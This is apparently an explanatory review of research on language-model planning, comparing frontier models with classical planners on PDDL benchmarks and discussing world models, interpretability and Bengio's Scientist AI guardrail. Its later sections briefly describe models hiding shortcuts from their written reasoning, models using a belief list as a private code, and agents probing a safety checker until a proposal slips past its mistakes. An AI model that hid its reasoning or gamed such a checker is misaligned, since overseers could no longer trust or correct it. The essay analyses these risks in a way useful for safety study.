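The best-known skeptics are Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument. Valmeekam and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models couldn't simulate how actions change a state, and instead produced plans close to ones they had already seen. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues added that a language model has no internal world model, so it can offer ideas to a planner but can't produce correct plans by itself.

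*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) reviews good evidence that language models have trouble planning. Plans that looked plausible often failed a machine check, especially after researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Chain-of-thought prompting helped in Blocksworld only when the prompt was narrowly tailored to the problem. Plans got worse when models criticized their own work, but improved with feedback from a reliable outside program.

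That last result led to *LLM-Modulo*, which pairs a language model with external checkers. The model proposes a plan, and a checker steps through it using the rules of the task. If an action is impossible or the plan misses the goal, the checker reports the fault and the model tries again. The system releases only plans that pass, so every released plan is valid as long as the checker's rules are right.

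A model paired with a checker may still fail to find a plan. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being valid and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is valid is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 1%. Error messages can improve these odds, but a checker mostly helps a model that already produces valid plans occasionally. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% to 12% of a set of Sokoban puzzles alone and about 43% with LLM-Modulo.

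Most of this evidence is old, covering models from GPT-3 to o1-preview, which came out in September 2024 and was among the first trained to reason at length. The reasoning models did much better than their predecessors but were still unreliable on larger problems and on problems with disguised names.

The 2026 experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately used older models without such training, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families. They described 50 tasks in ordinary English and checked the answers against hidden PDDL rules. GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting did best, producing valid plans for 78% of the solvable tasks. Tree of Thoughts, the search method, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

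The models did worse when they acted one step at a time, and none solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks. They could request the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt. This setting should have been no harder, since a model could write a whole plan first and then carry it out. But the models checked the state before only 7% of their actions, and most of their failures were impossible actions. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognized them as unsolvable in only 9% of attempts.

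### A test on 360 new tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave newer models a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, the skeptics' own benchmark, have at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans took more than 1,000 steps.

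Each language model got the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. A standard program, VAL, checked the models' plans. For comparison, three classical planners, which search through states using the PDDL rules, had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. They were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition.

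In a second version of the test, random strings replaced every name. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved:

| System | Ordinary names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
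| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Language models can now plan by reasoning in text. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, and one of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Even stronger models have come out since.

Gemini's lead over the planners is less secure. It solved more tasks than all three planners in four of the eight domains, and fewer than the best planner in the other four. In Rovers, it solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. Without Childsnack, a domain with repetitive plans, Scorpion Maidu would lead Gemini by 211 tasks to 201.

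The scrambled test doesn't completely rule out memory either. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the domains from their structure alone, for example identifying Sokoban as a game about pushing boxes on a grid. But with scrambled names, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognized, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

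Corrêa and colleagues also report that classical planners still have some advantages over language models. These planners often solve a task in seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory to run. There is also no guarantee that a language model's plan is valid, or that the model will find a plan if one exists. A checker like VAL can verify a plan, but it can't ensure that the model finds one.

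The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on that in Blocksworld. They report near-perfect precision in their abstract, but their detailed results are weaker. In one series of problems, the model had to dig one block out of each of many towers and build a new tower from those blocks. It solved about 58% of these problems but found the shortest plan for only 21%. With two target blocks in each tower, it solved as many problems but found the shortest plan for only 10%, and its plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. A planner designed to find shortest plans solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

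In a June 2026 talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*, part of the automated planning conference ICAPS, Seipp argued that a language model is rarely the best choice of planner, even though the newest ones can beat classical planners in several domains. Having the model write parts of a planner is faster and cheaper, and it can preserve guarantees such as finding the shortest plan. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) describe a wider shift toward planners that hardly need a language model once they are running.

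### One model with and without a planner

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested what an explicit model adds to a language model by giving the same language model each problem with and without a planning pipeline. Comparing a language model with a classical planner doesn't show this. In the pipeline, the language model turns an English description into PDDL rules and a PDDL problem, and a classical planner searches for a plan. Further calls to the language model repair the PDDL using the error logs, for up to four rounds. The language model then translates the plan back into English.

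The first four tasks in the table come from PlanBench, and two of them use disguised names. The last three are scheduling problems:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with pipeline | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, disguised | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
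| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The pipeline greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on PlanBench but barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini had little room to improve on these tasks, so the pipeline might still help it on harder ones.

Without the pipeline, GPT-5.4 averaged a strangely low 28% on PlanBench, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 may have answered with little or no reasoning, in which case the table shows how much a planner helps a model that isn't reasoning at length. The grading may also have lowered its score, because GPT-5-mini checked whether each plan matched a reference answer and could have rejected valid plans that differed from it.

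The pipeline didn't help GPT-5.4 with the scheduling problems, which are mostly about satisfying constraints.

Explicit search still has a clear advantage when a model has to plan from pictures. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) turns images into symbolic states and then searches for a plan. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, it did much better in every domain than the same model planning directly. Using the model to guide the search as well made no difference in five of six domains.

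A separate planning step doesn't necessarily help the newest models. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), where models from the GPT-6 generation controlled a robot, an extra call that split the task into subtasks made the robot slower and didn't improve the results. This tested a written plan, not a world model, but it fits with the SR²AM experiments, where removing the structure of written plans lowered scores by at most a point or two.

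*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for an explicit model. The paper uses a game that starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2. On each turn, a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. One player wins if a single number is left, and the other wins if the total exceeds 20. A language model turned the rules into a simulator, and a small program practiced in it for 30,000 games. The program then won 79% of its games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which won 11%.

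The language models made mistakes in tracking the state, such as choosing a number that had already disappeared. But only their opponent had practiced, so the result doesn't show how much of the opponent's advantage came from its explicit state. Alaswad and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not proof that world models are better.

### Unfamiliar names and long corridors

If a model plans by tracking states, changing the names of a problem's actions and predicates shouldn't matter. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested this with Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. They gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. The possible states and shortest plans stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% after all of them were replaced.

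That is a drop from 27 problems to 16, and the error ranges overlap slightly. The model was also limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, which left little room for reasoning. Newer models depend less on names. Scrambling reduced Qwen's successes by 41%, about as much as DeepSeek-R1's in the test by Corrêa and colleagues, but it reduced GPT-5's by 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6%. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens to achieve this, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

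Other failures have little to do with choosing actions. Monti and colleagues reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between. The solution is to move in one direction the right number of times. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b became less accurate once the solution took more than about 25 moves.

The researchers think the models lose count. The map is a long row of identical characters, and errors compound as they do in a rollout. A model with a 2% chance of miscounting at each square will count 25 squares correctly only 60% of the time. The objects in the much longer plans that Corrêa and colleagues checked had their own names, which probably made them easier to track.

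An external planner helped only modestly. GPT-5-mini described each corridor as a PDDL problem, using rules that a person had already written and checked, and a classical planner solved it. The PDDL had syntax errors in 7 of 320 attempts. The other failures came from valid PDDL that described the corridor incorrectly, often giving it the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved a problem that didn't match the actual corridor.

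Monti and colleagues suggest that such failures reflect limits of the models' design that more reasoning may not overcome. One artificial task and three models are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The failure on this task would also be easy to fix, since a model that can run code can count the squares with one line.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about eight planning skills. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action was possible and what state it would produce. They helped little with whether a state could ever be reached, or which facts every successful plan would have to make true along the way, and this weakness might be harder to fix.

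So a model can predict each step well and still fail to identify which states a sequence of steps can reach. The researchers also had models keep files listing the states they had visited and the dead ends they had found. Seven of the eight models that could use this setup were no more accurate overall with it than with an ordinary chain of thought. Much larger models may not have the same weakness.

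### Tracking states in a chain of thought

A chain of thought can substitute for a world model, as in one problem that Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro. The problem has 50 blocks, and the goal is to put block b3 on block b16. The starting facts are in random order, so the model has to work out which blocks form each tower. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model starts from "b34 is on b3", looks for the block on top of b34, and continues until it has listed all seven blocks above b3. It then finds three blocks above b16.

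The model plans to move these ten blocks to the table, then pick up b3 and stack it on b16. Moving a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan has 10 × 2 + 2 = 22 actions. Before giving the last move, the model writes that b3 will be on the table and b16 will be clear after the first ten moves. It uses this partial prediction of the state to check that the last move is possible.

Across all the problems it solved, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan. One would expect a steady rate from a model that works through a plan in order, but it would also fit a model that repeats a familiar routine. Bohnet and colleagues can't rule out the second explanation, and they saw only summaries of the reasoning.

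A prompt can make this kind of tracking more complete. In *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, Li and Kingsford (2026) used liquid-mixing problems, where a plan has to specify exact amounts. In one, three vessels each hold 10 liters of a different liquid, and the goal is 5 liters of a mixture that is 40% the first, 40% the second and 20% the third. The model has to calculate the amounts to pour, which are 2, 2 and 1 liters. They prompted the model to compare the current state with the goal, calculate the next amount, and write down the contents of every vessel after each pour. If the model has made a mistake, the next comparison may reveal it. The prompt improved results for models from several companies.

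Li and Kingsford compared it with AoT+, a method that prompts a model to write out a search in a single text. The model tries a line of moves, returns to an earlier point if that line fails, and periodically restates the current state to keep track of it. RAP does much the same with tree search, but a program stores the states and selects which branch to extend. In a chain of thought, the language model does both, and nothing stops it from skipping a state or continuing down a dead end.

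Explicit models and reasoning in text therefore differ in degree. When a language model writes out what each move will change, it is using a world model in the sense of T(s'|s,a). Better planning in text is evidence that a system doesn't need a separate component to predict states, but planning may still depend on those predictions.

### Reading, checking and replacing the parts

Keeping the belief, world model, goal and planner separate may be useful even if it doesn't improve performance. Suppose Ana's robot goes to the dishwasher for her cup. If the robot stores its belief separately, someone who wants to know why it went there can see that it assigns a probability of 0.91 to the cup being in the dishwasher. They can change that to 0.10 and run the planner again to see whether the robot would go to the cupboard instead. They can also compare the world model's predictions with what happened,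 or replace the goal without retraining anything else.

A robot's chain of thought may include the sentence "the cup is probably in the dishwasher", but changing that sentence might not change what the robot does. Written reasoning can also leave out what caused an action. If training penalizes a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

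A model may also fail to follow its own written plan, even one as neatly formatted as SR²AM's. Similarly, the model that Okcu and colleagues tested walked into walls it had correctly reported.

It matters most whether the system computes its action from the part that people can read. Schema's agent searches for plans by running its program, so an error in the program affects the plan. In Agent-BRACE, the action model gets information about earlier events only through the written list of beliefs. This safeguard is incomplete because the two models train together and could learn to use the list's wording as a private code.

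The learned states of JEPA or MuZero are harder to inspect. People can compare the models' predictions with what happens, but they can't read the numbers in those states as they would read a list of facts. A world model can be a separate component and still be almost as opaque as the rest of the network.

### A world model without goals

Yoshua Bengio has proposed using a separate world model to make other AI systems safer. Worden (2026) describes the proposal, called Scientist AI, in *AI and World Models*. The system has a world model, which forms theories about the world from evidence, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. It doesn't take actions itself. Its answers list several possibilities with their probabilities, so it can express doubt instead of committing to one theory.

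Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for an agent. Suppose Ana's robot proposes to carry a pan of hot oil past her. The world model estimates a 4% chance that the oil will burn her, which exceeds the 1% limit, so the system blocks the action. The robot's planner has a reason to favor the quick route, but a predictor without goals should have no incentive to understate the danger.

A world model used to check an agent's proposals could still be wrong, and an agent that keeps revising its proposals until one passes will tend to find the model's mistakes. This is another form of model exploitation. A world model also can't decide what counts as harm or how much risk to accept, so people have to make those decisions.

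Worden argues that such a model must cover people as well as physics. A model limited to heat, weight and motion could not show why a robot shouldn't tell Ben what Ana had said about him in private. For that, the model would also have to predict how Ben would react and how his reaction would affect his friendship with Ana.

He also argues that people should build the model from symbols and ordinary software, because nobody can form a usable theory of how a large neural network behaves. His example is a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests shows only that those 120 entries are right. If the program instead follows the rules of multiplication, a person can prove that it works for every pair of numbers.

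The comparison with neural networks is overstated. Researchers have found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT and changed the model's moves by editing that representation, so people can learn more about a network than its answers. But this is far from proof that a network will behave safely in a new situation. Worden's alternative also has a serious problem, because nobody knows how to write down the rules of human social life, and even the rules for *SIMMER*'s simulated kitchen can miss hazards.
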